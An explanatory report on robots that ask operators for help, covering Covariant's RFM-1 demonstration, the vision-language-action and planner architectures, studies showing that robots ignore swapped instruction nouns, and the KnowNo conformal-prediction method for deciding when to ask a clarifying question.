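# Robots that ask operators for help: human-in-the-loop control of language-conditioned robots

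## What it means for a robot to ask for help

A language-conditioned robot takes instructions in ordinary words. A person types "pick all the red apples", and software on the robot turns the sentence into motion. Under human-in-the-loop control, the robot hands some decisions back to a person. It may ask what the instruction means, report that it is stuck, or let the person take the controls for a while. Robots have asked people for help since at least the early 2000s. Large models trained on text and images have since made it much easier to build a robot that can follow a free-form instruction and ask a sensible question about it. It is harder to build one that reliably asks at the right moment.

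The design became widely known through a warehouse robot. In March 2024 Covariant, whose software runs robot arms that pick goods out of bins, released a model named RFM-1. *Conversational Robots*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports one exchange from a demonstration. When the robot could not pick up an item, it produced the message "I cannot get a good grasp. Do you have any suggestions?" The operator advised it to go to a point 2 cm from the item's top and gently tip the item over. The robot did so and found a new way to pick it up.

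In that case, the operator helped with one sentence about a shove, and the robot worked out the new grasp by itself. The operator did not have to drive the arm or edit any code.

### How RFM-1 produced a question

RFM-1 is a robot foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, including robot data, and used to control robots on many tasks. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Covariant's team started with a language model already trained on text, then trained it further on text, images, video, robot actions and sensor readings. Software converts each of these into tokens, small units that the model can handle in a single sequence. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it by estimating the probability p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), whether x_t is a piece of a word, a piece of an image or part of a command to the arm.

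This one calculation gives the model three abilities. Given a picture of a bin, it can answer in words whether there is any fruit in it, then answer follow-up questions about type and colour. Given an instruction to pick something, it generates tokens for actions, a mixture of high-level actions and low-level commands. When the robot cannot carry out an instruction, the model can generate a request to the operator for guidance, again in words. It can also generate a picture of the bin as it would look with the item gone, or a short video of the robot at work. Covariant's idea was that the robot could use these to compare possible actions before moving. Most current robots divide the work between words and motion differently, but these three abilities are still the ones that matter here.

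In this design, a request for help can simply be another continuation of the sequence. It is much less clear what makes the system ask instead of trying again, and descriptions from the time disagree. In *Giving Robots Human-like Reasoning Capabilities*, the Covariant team's own account, Sohn, Nagabandi and colleagues wrote that a robot having trouble with an item can tell the operator and suggest why. SiliconANGLE's *Covariant develops video-generating AI model for powering warehouse robots* (2024) reports that the robot asks when it cannot complete the task on its own. MIT Technology Review's *An OpenAI spinoff has built an AI model that helps robots learn* reports that the message comes when the model *predicts* that it will not get a proper grasp.

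These triggers have different consequences. A question before the first attempt delays the work. If the robot asks only after several failed attempts, it may already have crushed a box. FavTutor, a programming-education site that summarised Covariant's blog post, reports that the company admitted its orchestration logic (the code that decides what runs when) was still mostly ordinary Python and C++. The question to the operator could therefore have come from the trained model's estimate of its chances or from a hand-written rule such as "after three failed grasps, ask", and Covariant's launch material does not show which.

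### What the demonstration was evidence for

All of this comes from demonstrations by Covariant, which was selling the model. It showed RFM-1 by appointment at its headquarters and for four days at a trade fair in Atlanta. The performance figures that accompanied the launch, up to 1,000 successful cycles an hour and precision above 99%, describe Covariant's robots in general, not their requests for help. The company appears never to have published RFM-1's help rate (the share of steps or trials in which the robot asks for help), how often a pick succeeded after the operator answered, or how often the robot's explanation of its problem was correct.

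Peter Chen, then Covariant's chief executive, invited an MIT Technology Review reporter to type anything into the chat window while watching a live feed of the robot. The reporter asked it to return the banana to "Tote Two". The robot picked up a sponge, then an apple, then a series of other items before it picked up the banana. Chen explained that the model did not understand the new concept and might not work well where it lacked good training data. The article does not mention the robot asking for help.

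That is one anecdote and can't establish a failure rate, but the pattern would worry someone who relied on the robot's questions. Covariant could show a well-phrased request for help with a poor grip, which is a routine problem for a picking robot. Given an instruction outside its experience, the robot kept picking instead of asking for help. The gap in training that causes the mistake may also leave the model without any sign that it is making one, and in that case the robot won't ask for help when a person would most want it to.

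### What became of RFM-1

It is unclear how much the model was used. *Conversational Robots* describes it as available to Covariant's customers, while SiliconANGLE, on launch day, expected the rollout to begin in the coming months. Less than six months after the launch, on 30 August 2024 (the date given in Robotics 24/7's *Amazon hires three of the founders of AI robotics company Covariant*), Amazon announced that it was taking a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's robot foundation models and hiring three of the founders, Chen, Pieter Abbeel and Rocky Duan, along with about a quarter of the staff. Covariant would continue to serve its existing customers.

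*Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, another DeepLearning.AI item, names RFM-1 as the licensed model and points out the difference in scale: Covariant maintained hundreds of robots, Amazon more than 750,000. (A whistleblower later alleged to regulators that the deal was an acquisition in disguise, according to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025), which relays a Washington Post report. The complaint is an allegation and concerns antitrust law, not the technology.)

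No talking robots from the licence were visible on Amazon's warehouse floors by 2026. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, from June of that year, reports that Amazon had put more than a million robots into its warehouses and that none could yet "talk" with employees. Amazon was piloting a new version of Proteus, a low wheeled robot that moves carts, in its labs. This version takes instructions in plain language, and Amazon planned to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Engadget does not connect it with Covariant, and describes workers talking to the robot but not the robot talking to them. Amazon may well use RFM-1 or its descendants out of public view, but the public has seen only a memorable demonstration and no operating record.

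### Robots that asked before language models

Robots that ask for help predate the language-conditioned robots in this report. In 2001 Terrence Fong, at Carnegie Mellon University, described a remotely driven vehicle that asked its driver questions, such as whether it could safely drive through something its sensors had flagged as an obstacle. The best-known example came about a decade later at the same university, where Manuela Veloso's group built the CoBots, wheeled robots that carried things and escorted visitors through the corridors. They had no arms, so a CoBot that needed another floor went to the lift and asked whoever was nearby to press the button. Veloso, Stephanie Rosenthal and Joydeep Biswas used the term "symbiotic autonomy" for this arrangement, in which a robot does jobs for people who help it with the few things it cannot do. The CoBots covered more than 1,000 kilometres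 this way.

This worked so well because the designers knew in advance where the robots would need help. A CoBot has no arms, so it never had to estimate from camera images whether it could press a lift button. Its plan included a request for help at a fixed point in every trip by lift. For a robot running a large learned model, the need for help depends on the particular item, bin and instruction. A program has to estimate that need each time, and the estimate can be wrong.

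### The loop, from instruction to learning

The exchange about the bad grasp is part of a longer cycle: instruct, plan, act, monitor, ask, receive help, resume, learn. An order for red apples can illustrate each step and introduce the field's vocabulary.

The operator is the person, on site or remote, who gives the robot its instruction, answers its requests and can take control. In many robots, a planner, which is a language or vision-language model, then chooses the next step in words ("pick the apple by the left wall"). It leaves the motion to a policy, which maps the robot's observations to its next action. A policy can be a set of hand-written rules, but increasingly it is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes images and a text instruction and outputs robot actions. Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* describes VLAs as a type of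 robot foundation model that combines sight, understanding and movement. Some robots have no separate planner. RFM-1, for example, generated high-level actions and low-level commands in the same stream of tokens.

Many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy gets a new image. Chunks tend to make motion smoother, and they save computation. But if the apple slips from the gripper halfway through a chunk, the policy has no image showing the slip until the chunk is over. Something else has to monitor the task in the meantime, perhaps a pressure sensor in the suction cup or a separate program that scores how the task is going. Without this monitoring step, or some self-assessment by the model, nothing prompts the robot to ask for help in the middle of a failing movement.

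A help request is a message that asks the operator to make a decision or control a movement. In the Covariant demonstration, the operator decided on a strategy and the robot carried out the movements. In other systems, the operator takes over and drives the robot directly for a time.

A robot can ask for help at a sensible moment, get good advice, and still fail when it resumes the task. The item may now be lying on its side, or the operator may have left the arm in a pose that the policy rarely encountered in training. Any plan made before the interruption is also out of date, because the scene has changed.

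Sohn and colleagues wrote that the robot can apply a newly taught strategy to future actions, but they gave no measurements of this. Measurements would be useful because a strategy that suits one object may not suit another. Gently knocking an item over is good advice for an upright carton but bad advice for an open jar, so a robot that remembers the strategy also has to work out when it applies.

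### Four reasons to ask

A robot can have quite different grounds for stopping to ask, and they call for different answers.

| Reason | Example at a picking station | When it can come to light | What the operator supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction is ambiguous | "Pick the apple", with three apples in the bin | Before any motion | The intended meaning |
| The robot cannot or should not do it | The item is too heavy for the arm, or the order would break a glass jar | Usually before any motion | A changed task, or a decision to drop it |
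| The movement is failing | The suction cup keeps losing its hold | During the motion | A new strategy, or a takeover |
| The situation is unfamiliar | A kind of packaging absent from the training data | At any point, or not at all | A judgement on whether to go on |

Ambiguity is the one case in which a better robot would still need to ask as often. A robot arm that never drops anything still cannot determine which of three apples the person meant unless the context makes it clear. A question about what the instruction means, asked before acting, is a clarification. Researchers have developed statistical triggers for clarification, with a limit set in advance on how uncertain the planner may be before it has to ask.

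To recognize an instruction that it cannot or should not carry out, a robot needs a standard from outside the scene. For example, a photograph of a glass jar does not show that throwing the jar is against the rules. A failing movement is probably the easiest of the four cases to detect, because it leaves physical traces such as lost suction or an item that hasn't moved. Unfamiliarity is the hardest to judge because it is only a sign of possible trouble. Many unfamiliar packages are easy to pick up, and a robot that stopped for each of them would tire its operator.

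A robot's behavior does not always show what kind of problem it has. In the banana episode, the robot appeared unable to find a banana. Chen's explanation suggests the problem was unfamiliarity, since the instruction to return something involved a concept the model had not learned. Clarification might have helped, but only if the model had detected that it was needed.

Mislabelling matters because the operator acts on the reason given. When the robot reports a poor grip, a natural reply is to tell it to use eight suction cups instead of six, as in the MIT Technology Review example. If the package is stuck to the bottom of the bin, that advice won't help, and the operator may need several rounds to find out why.

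### Waiting for a person, or being watched by one

Engineers distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, the robot proposes an action or asks a question, then waits for the person to respond. With a human on the loop, the robot carries on by default while a person watches and may step in. If the person leaves, the first robot stays idle, while the second keeps working even if it is making mistakes.

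A robot that asks for help is an awkward mixture of the two. Most of the time it works alone, possibly with nobody watching, which makes it commercially attractive because one operator can look after several robots. When it asks for help, it becomes a robot with a human in the loop, but its software decides when that happens. An operator watching a video feed could have seen the sponge come out of the bin and pressed stop, while one waiting for a message would have kept waiting. Watching fails when the operator's attention drifts, as it does over a long shift, and asking fails when the software does not detect the problem. Requests add a second chance to catch an error if someone is also watching the robot, but if they replace the watcher, catching the error depends on the same machine that is making it.

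A robot's help rate, the share of picks on which it asks for help, does not measure how many failures it flags in time. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 picks an hour, of which ten would fail without help. If it asks before eight of those ten, two failures an hour happen without warning. In general, the number of unflagged failures is N × f × (1 − r), where N is the number of picks, f is the share that would fail without help, and r is the share of those failures that the robot flags in time. Suppose the robot also asks needlessly on 20 of the 990 picks that would have succeeded. The operator then receives 28 requests an hour, about one every two minutes, and the help rate is 2.8%. A second robot could also ask 28 times an hour, but only about picks that would have succeeded. Its help rate and its operator's workload would be the same, but it would flag none of the ten failures.

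## How one model answers questions and produces motion

To report a failure, a robot needs software that can produce a message. Many models that move robot arms can't do this because they take in images and a sentence and output only numbers for the motors. Such a robot can ask for help only if engineers also train its model to produce words or put another program around it that can.

### From pixels to motor commands

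Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, builds a family of VLAs named after the Greek letter π. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent member in enough detail to follow a command from start to finish.

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Some 4 billion of them belong to a vision-language model, Google's Gemma 3, which had already learned from text and images before it had anything to do with robots. Up to four cameras supply pictures, each with as many as six earlier frames taken a second apart. A vision encoder turns the pictures into tokens. The written instruction becomes tokens too, and so do the angles of the robot's joints. The network then updates the internal values of each token using information from others, so the token for "bowl" can take on information from the part of the picture where a bowl is. (It *can* do so, but training may leave that link weak.)

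Up to this point, the network does the same processing as it would to answer a question about the picture. To produce motion, a second, smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, takes the larger network's internal values as input and outputs target positions for the arm. An ordinary controller drives the motors towards those targets.

### Actions as tokens

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of getting actions out of a vision-language-action model. One uses a separate decoder, like the action expert in π0.7. The other reuses the model's vocabulary and treats each action as a string of tokens, much as RFM-1 did.

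OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, is a simple case of the token method. One action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and has one token for each bin. On a scale from −1 to 1, a value of 0.30 falls in bin 166, counting from zero. The model then generates the seven tokens one after another, and the probability of the whole action a, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ, is

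p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a₁ | o, ℓ) × p(a₂ | a₁, o, ℓ) × … × p(a₇ | a₁, …, a₆, o, ℓ).

The robot makes this one small movement, takes a new picture, and starts again. Each movement is therefore based on a current picture, but generating every number separately is slow. π0-FAST, another Physical Intelligence model, compresses a chunk of actions into a few tokens, so it has less to generate.

### Actions as a flow out of noise

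The action expert in π0.7 uses flow matching, which produces all the numbers in a chunk together. Training begins with a chunk A that a person demonstrated, here a table of 50 successive actions. Software fills a second table, ε, with random noise and mixes the two:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture, the value of τ, the observation and the instruction. It learns to output the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration, which is A − ε, by reducing the squared error

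‖v(A_τ, τ, o, ℓ) − (A − ε)‖².

In use, the software has no demonstration to aim at, so it starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a step of size δ in the direction v that the network predicts: A_{τ+δ} = A_τ + δ·v. π0.7 takes five steps, so δ is 0.2. If one number in the table starts at −0.6 and the network predicts a direction of +1.0 at every step, the number moves to −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and finally 0.4, which the software sends to the arm.

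Flow matching starts from noise because a task often has several good solutions. If half the demonstrators reached for a bowl on the left and half for a bowl on the right, a network trained to give one best guess under squared error would tend towards the average and send the gripper into the gap between them. With flow matching, one noise sample can lead to a complete reach to the left and another to a complete reach to the right.

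Models also differ in how much of a chunk the robot carries out before the policy computes a new one. The first three rows below come from experiments in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) on LIBERO, a family of simulated tabletop tasks. The last row comes from Ai and colleagues.

| Model | How it produces actions | Actions predicted at once | Actions executed before replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
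| OpenVLA | Tokens | 1 | 1 |
| π0-FAST | Compressed tokens | 10 | 5 |
| π0 | Flow matching | 50 | 5 |
| π0.7 | Flow matching | 50 | 15 or 25 |

Whoever runs the robot can change how many actions it executes from each chunk. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots carry out 50 actions a second, so a full 50-action chunk from π0.7 takes one second and 25 actions take half a second. To avoid pauses, the policy computes the next chunk while the arm is still moving, and the team trained it to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Even a new chunk can therefore be based on an image that is about a quarter of a second old.

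### Why a pure VLA has no way to ask

No setting of the seven numbers can express a question such as "which bowl?" The arm could stay still, but the operator couldn't tell whether it was asking for help, stuck or finished. Ma and colleagues count idling as one of the signs that a policy is failing.

The training data also give the policy no examples of leaving a decision to someone else. Physical Intelligence trains its VLA to maximise the average of log π(a | o, C), where a is the recorded actions, o is the observation and C is the prompt. In every robot example, the correct output is a movement. People who record demonstrations normally know which object to pick up, so they don't stop to ask.

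Given two bowls and the instruction "put the bowl in the microwave", such a policy will reach for one of them, and the motion will look confident to an onlooker. If its training data favoured neither bowl, the random noise at the start of flow matching may determine which one it picks. If the data favoured the bowl on the left, it will probably pick that one every time.

Engineers can try to estimate uncertainty from the numbers the model computes. A token model gives a probability for each action token, although a low probability may only mean that there are two equally good ways to grip the same bowl. Flow matching doesn't give a simple probability for the finished chunk, so a program would have to draw several chunks and compare them, or examine the network's internal values. With either kind of model, something other than the VLA has to turn the uncertainty into a question, whether a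 monitor, a rule, or a model that can write.

### One model for words and motion

The most direct solution is to have the same model produce both text and motion. RFM-1 worked this way, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a VLA that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Training on questions about pictures also helps a model keep its ability to answer them, and π0.7's training data include such questions alongside the robot recordings. This training doesn't enable π0.7 to ask operators for help, because its action expert still produces only movements.

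Suppose a single model of this kind receives the instruction about the microwave and a picture of a counter with a white bowl and a blue one. Its first token may begin a question ("Which bowl do you mean?") or a movement, depending on its training. A model trained on thousands of examples where a movement follows such an instruction, and hardly any where a question does, will most likely move. If it generates a question instead, the surrounding software has to hold the arm still, show the question to the operator, add the answer to the sequence, and let the model continue.

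A designer can avoid this by making the model always answer a fixed question before it acts, such as whether more than one object fits the instruction. This guarantees an opportunity to ask, but not that the arm will follow the answer. If the model writes "I will take the white bowl", those words become part of the input for the actions that follow, but the arm can still reach for the blue one.

### A planner above a VLA

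The more common arrangement in recent systems leaves the words to a planner and the motion to a VLA.

Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) already describes such a pair, and the company released a new generation in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") that talks with people, works out the steps, hands them to a VLA, and tracks progress until the task is done. The planner outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, so it can't move a joint by itself. It writes a call to another program, which might be the VLA, a web search, or a message to the operator. Asking for help therefore needs no special mechanism. By November the company had a newer VLA, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*,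 presented as its most capable so far.

Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, uses more layers in its Helix 02 software. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes three. System 2 handles language and planning. System 1 connects the sensors to the joints and runs 200 times a second, while System 0, a small network for balance and coordination, runs 1,000 times a second. A question about bowls would have to come from System 2, because the faster layers only handle movement. Figure's film shows a robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The Decoder notes that the company gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts the film took.

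In π0.7, the prompt has one slot for the overall task and another for the current subtask, such as "open the fridge door". As the robot works, either a person or a planner, a second network with the same architecture, can fill the subtask slot. Ai and colleagues call it coaching when a person does this. They coached the robot through putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no robot data, with instructions like "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

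When the instruction fits both bowls, a good planner detects the ambiguity, asks the operator which one is meant, receives the answer "the white one", and writes the subtask "pick up the white bowl". A weaker planner passes on "pick up the bowl". The VLA cannot ask which bowl is meant, so it moves the arm to one of them without alerting anyone to the ambiguity. The planner may detect a mistake afterwards in the camera image, but only if it had detected that there was a choice.

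A robot can fail at a subtask even when the planner has chosen the right one. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports Google DeepMind's own test figures. With one type of hand on a humanoid robot, the July VLA succeeded in 68.4% of attempts to pick objects from a table and 45.7% of attempts from the floor. The planner also has to judge from video how the task is going. ER 2 placed a task's progress in the right one of five bands (0–20% done, 20–40%, and so on) 57.4% of the time, but scored 91.3% at finding the moment when an action should stop or was complete. A robot that asks for help halfway through a task needs to estimate its progress as well as recognize when to stop.

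### A general model with a library of skills

Another layout leaves out the VLA. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general vision-language model, to a Unitree G1 humanoid at Stanford in September 2026. Astra chooses from a library of skills: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, and pick from a drawer. Each skill accepts a target and returns a result, so if a grasp fails, Astra can use that information in its next decision. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a general model had already controlled a robot by writing code, with no extra training on robot actions.

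In HomeBody, the model selects an object in the picture from the robot's camera, and the pick skill grasps it. In the bowl example, Astra would have to mark the white bowl or the blue one before the arm moved. Software could show that mark to the operator, or hold the robot back until the operator approves it. In the planner layout, the model may instead pass its choice as a phrase, which the VLA still has to connect to an object.

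The library also makes some limits explicit. It contains a skill for opening drawers but none for opening a microwave. If the microwave door is shut, the general model can compare the task with its list of skills and find that one is missing, which is a good reason to ask for help. A VLA might simply pull at the door using whatever motion it learned in training. However, a robot with a skill library can do fewer things, since someone has to build a skill for every kind of movement.

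HomeBody's demonstrations also show that a robot can sometimes use memory instead of asking a question. In one, a person says, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The medicine is out of sight, so the system searches pictures it stored while exploring the kitchen, finds the right drawer, and fetches the medicine. Faced with two bowls, it might remember which one held somebody's lunch. This works well as long as the memory is right, but if it's wrong, the robot acts on a guess when it could have asked. Huh and colleagues demonstrate two tasks in one kitchen, which is enough to show that the arrangement can work but gives little evidence of how often it does.

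### Changing one noun

All three layouts assume that the words affect the movement. Jiang and colleagues tested that assumption for the VLA by changing a single noun.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on LIBERO-Object, a part of LIBERO that has ten scenes with six objects in each. Each scene comes with one standard target. The team kept the scene and the robot's starting position the same but replaced the target in the instruction with one of the other five objects, all of which were visible, within reach and present in the training data. Two of the models were VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, were "world-action models", which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The team then repeated the test with the two VLAs on real robots in six scenes. The table shows which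 object the robot made a committed attempt to reach.

| Setting | Policy | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots moved competently but acted on the wrong object. GR00T N1.7 completed the original task in 90.8% of the trials on the real robot. Under the standard instructions, all four models had scored above 98% on LIBERO-Object, and a buyer who saw only that score would conclude that they follow instructions very well.

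To check whether the new noun reached the network, the team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact off a model's internal values. The probes recovered the requested object almost perfectly. But they read the values belonging to the instruction's own tokens, where the noun enters the network, so they show that the name survives inside the model without showing whether the model connects it with the right object in the picture. An example from π0.5 suggests that the model may not make this connection. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the target's tokens stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up.

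Jiang and colleagues also used an attention-based measure to estimate how much the instruction contributes to the action. For π0.5, the instruction's share was between 25.6% and 27.9% on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. Images and the robot's own joint readings accounted for most of the rest. The team cautions that none of this establishes causation.

### Where the words lose their grip

The training data may explain this. If every scene v in a data set comes with just one instruction ℓ, then the scene determines the instruction, and p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v). A network can then reach the lowest possible training error without using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained with the instruction hidden succeeded in 44.6% of trials, averaged over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with the instruction.

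The loss function adds to the problem. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that VLA training measures error in physical space and leaves the policy to work out the relation to language. When two bowls stand side by side, reaching for the wrong one can be a small error in physical space, even though it is not the bowl the person asked for.

The instruction does matter when the scene leaves the task open. Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence in LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share the same scene, and π0.5's success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. In LIBERO-Object, the same change reduced it only from 98.2% to 64.9%. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of six VLA architectures, similarly concludes that the scene determines the movement and that language matters only when the scene is ambiguous.

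A counter with two bowls is ambiguous to a person, but not to the policy if the demonstrations in that kitchen always used the blue bowl. An instruction to take the white bowl then has to overcome everything the policy learned there.

The gap seems to depend on how a model is trained, and it may be narrowing. Ai and colleagues describe the same bias in earlier models and tested π0.7 for it. Their data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so they asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data only showed the opposite. π0.7 did considerably better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks, though for the microwave task it also needed a picture of the desired result, which a separate image model generated from the instruction. These results come from a company testing its own model on two tasks. They don't contradict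 the results of Jiang and colleagues, who tested π0.5. Ai and colleagues report success rates that were often above 90% on tasks π0.7 had seen in training and 60–80% on unfamiliar ones.

### A correct answer and a wrong movement

Suppose the operator asks the robot which bowl it will put in the microwave, and it correctly answers "the white one". In a single model, the answer and the movement share much of the network, but they are learned from different training examples and sometimes produced by different output networks. The answer can therefore depend on the instruction while the movement depends mostly on the picture. With a planner above a VLA, the answer comes from a model that doesn't control the arm, and it describes only what the planner will request. In a system like HomeBody, the spoken answer is also separate from the command, but the operator can compare it with the object the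 model has marked, so only the grasp can't be checked beforehand.

There is little direct evidence about spoken answers. Reading a noun from a network's internal values with a probe is only a proxy for hearing the robot say it. Still, the swapped-noun trials show that a policy can encode the right noun and reach for the wrong object, and the operator cannot tell from a fluent answer when this is happening.

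The same weakness affects the operator's answer. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, found that instructions with the same meaning can produce very different behaviour, and that for some tasks no wording works, either because the words don't affect what the VLA does or because it never learned the movement. They trained a second model to reword instructions and left the VLA's parameters unchanged. In the settings the second model was trained on, rewording raised performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. The VLA therefore already had some skill that the original wording failed to bring out. So when a robot asks "which bowl?" and the operator says "the white one", the planner may still have to reword the answer into an instruction the VLA will act on.

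## Asking before acting when an instruction is ambiguous

A planner that receives "put the bowl in the microwave" and a description of two bowls on a counter will usually favour one of them, if only slightly. The robot needs a rule for deciding when that preference is strong enough to act on. A fixed cut-off, such as "ask unless the model is 80% sure", can be unreliable because a language model that is 80% sure may be right 95% of the time on one kind of task and 60% on another. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed KnowNo, a method that computes the cut-off from examples so that the robot ends up with the right plan in a share of cases that its user sets in advance. Much of the later work on clarification builds on this method.

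### From an instruction to a multiple-choice question

KnowNo first needs a score for how strongly the planner favours each possible next step. The probability that the language model gives to the whole sentence is a poor measure because it is a product with one factor for every token, so longer sentences tend to get lower values. "Put the white bowl in the microwave" could score lower than "pick up the bowl" just because it has more words.

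KnowNo avoids this problem by prompting the language model twice. The first prompt contains a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four different options for the next step. Software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", then shuffles the five and labels them A to E. The second prompt contains this list, and the model has to choose the letter of the correct option. The probability that the model gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Because every letter is a single token, an option's length no longer affects the model's confidence in it.

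The difference was largest where the options varied most in length. In simulated tasks with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help on 79% of trials when KnowNo used letters and on every trial when it used sentence probabilities.

KnowNo then keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the operator to choose among them, using the options to word the question ("the white bowl or the blue one?"). If the right answer is "an option not listed here", the operator states the missing step. If none of the remaining options is right, the operator stops the robot.

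### Computing the threshold

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a calibration set of held-out examples to guarantee an error rate. To build the set, someone collects N scenarios of the kind the robot will meet, runs the language model on each one, and marks the correct option.

Let x_i stand for the scene, instruction and options in example i, and let y_i be the correct option. The model's confidence in that option is f(x_i)_{y_i}. Each example gets a nonconformity score,

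s_i = 1 − f(x_i)_{y_i},

which is high when the model gave the right answer little probability. The user chooses ε, the error rate to tolerate. The threshold q̂ is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/N empirical quantile of the scores. In practice this means sorting the scores from smallest to largest and taking the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scenario x, the robot keeps the options

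C(x) = { y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂ }.

Suppose there are 19 calibration examples and the user tolerates errors in 10% of cases. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.28. When the model gives 0.52 to the white bowl and 0.31 to the blue one, the robot keeps both and asks. When the model gives 0.81 to the white bowl and 0.12 to the blue one, the robot keeps only the white bowl and acts. If no option reaches 0.28, the set is empty, and KnowNo also asks.

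The robot asks more questions when the user tolerates fewer errors. With ε = 0.05, k rises to 19 and q̂ becomes the largest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.90, the method keeps any option with a confidence of 0.10 or more, so the robot now also asks about the case of 0.81 against 0.12. With fewer than nine examples, k exceeds N even at a 10% error rate, so there is no kth score and the method has to keep every option and ask every time.

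### Why the threshold gives a guarantee

The argument's only assumption is that the new scenario comes from the same source as the calibration examples, so that every ordering of the N + 1 scores is equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability.

In the example, put the new scenario's score together with the 19 calibration scores. (Nobody knows this score when the robot is in use, because it depends on the correct answer, but it exists.) The new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the 20, the second smallest, and so on. It is no larger than q̂ whenever it is among the 18 smallest, and the probability of that is 18/20, or 90%. A score no larger than q̂ means that the model gave the correct option a confidence of at least 1 − q̂, so the option is in the set. In general,

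P(y ∈ C(x)) = P(s ≤ q̂) ≥ k/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

The argument does not require the model's confidences to be accurate. If the model is bad at the task, it will give many correct answers low confidence during calibration. That raises q̂, which lowers the confidence an option needs to be kept, so the robot asks the operator more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their usual model, Google's PaLM 2, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever the options were. On the instructions for a kitchen robot, the right plan was still available 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86% of trials.

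### Calibrating once

The 90% in the example is an average over both new scenarios and possible calibration sets. An installer normally collects one calibration set and keeps it, and that set may happen to contain too many easy cases. Coverage (the share of new scenarios in which the robot's set of options includes the correct one) will then be lower than 90% for as long as the robot uses the threshold from that calibration set.

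KnowNo therefore uses a second guarantee, which applies to the calibration set that the user actually has. With probability at least 1 − δ over the drawing of the calibration set, coverage is at least

Beta⁻¹_{N+1−v, v}(δ), where v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋.

Coverage varies from one calibration set to the next according to a Beta distribution, and it falls below Beta⁻¹(δ) with probability δ. The error rate used to calculate the threshold, ε̂, must be smaller than ε, the error rate that the user wants to guarantee.

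For the 19 examples above, with ε̂ = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 0.70, so the user can be 99% sure only that coverage is at least 70%, well below 90%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, also with δ = 0.01. With that many, a user who wants to be 99% sure that the error rate is at most 15% has to calibrate for about 11%. Labelling the 400 examples took the team about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

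### Tasks with several steps

Clearing a table takes many decisions, and guaranteeing a success rate for each one does not guarantee the same rate for the whole task. If a task took three decisions, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, it would succeed only about 73% of the time. In practice, the decisions are not independent, because each action changes the situation the robot faces next.

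KnowNo deals with this by treating a whole task as one calibration example. Its confidence is the lowest that the model gave to the correct option at any step:

f(sequence) = min over t of f(x^t)_{y^t}.

If the model gave the correct options 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80 over three steps, the task's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The threshold is computed from the task scores as before.

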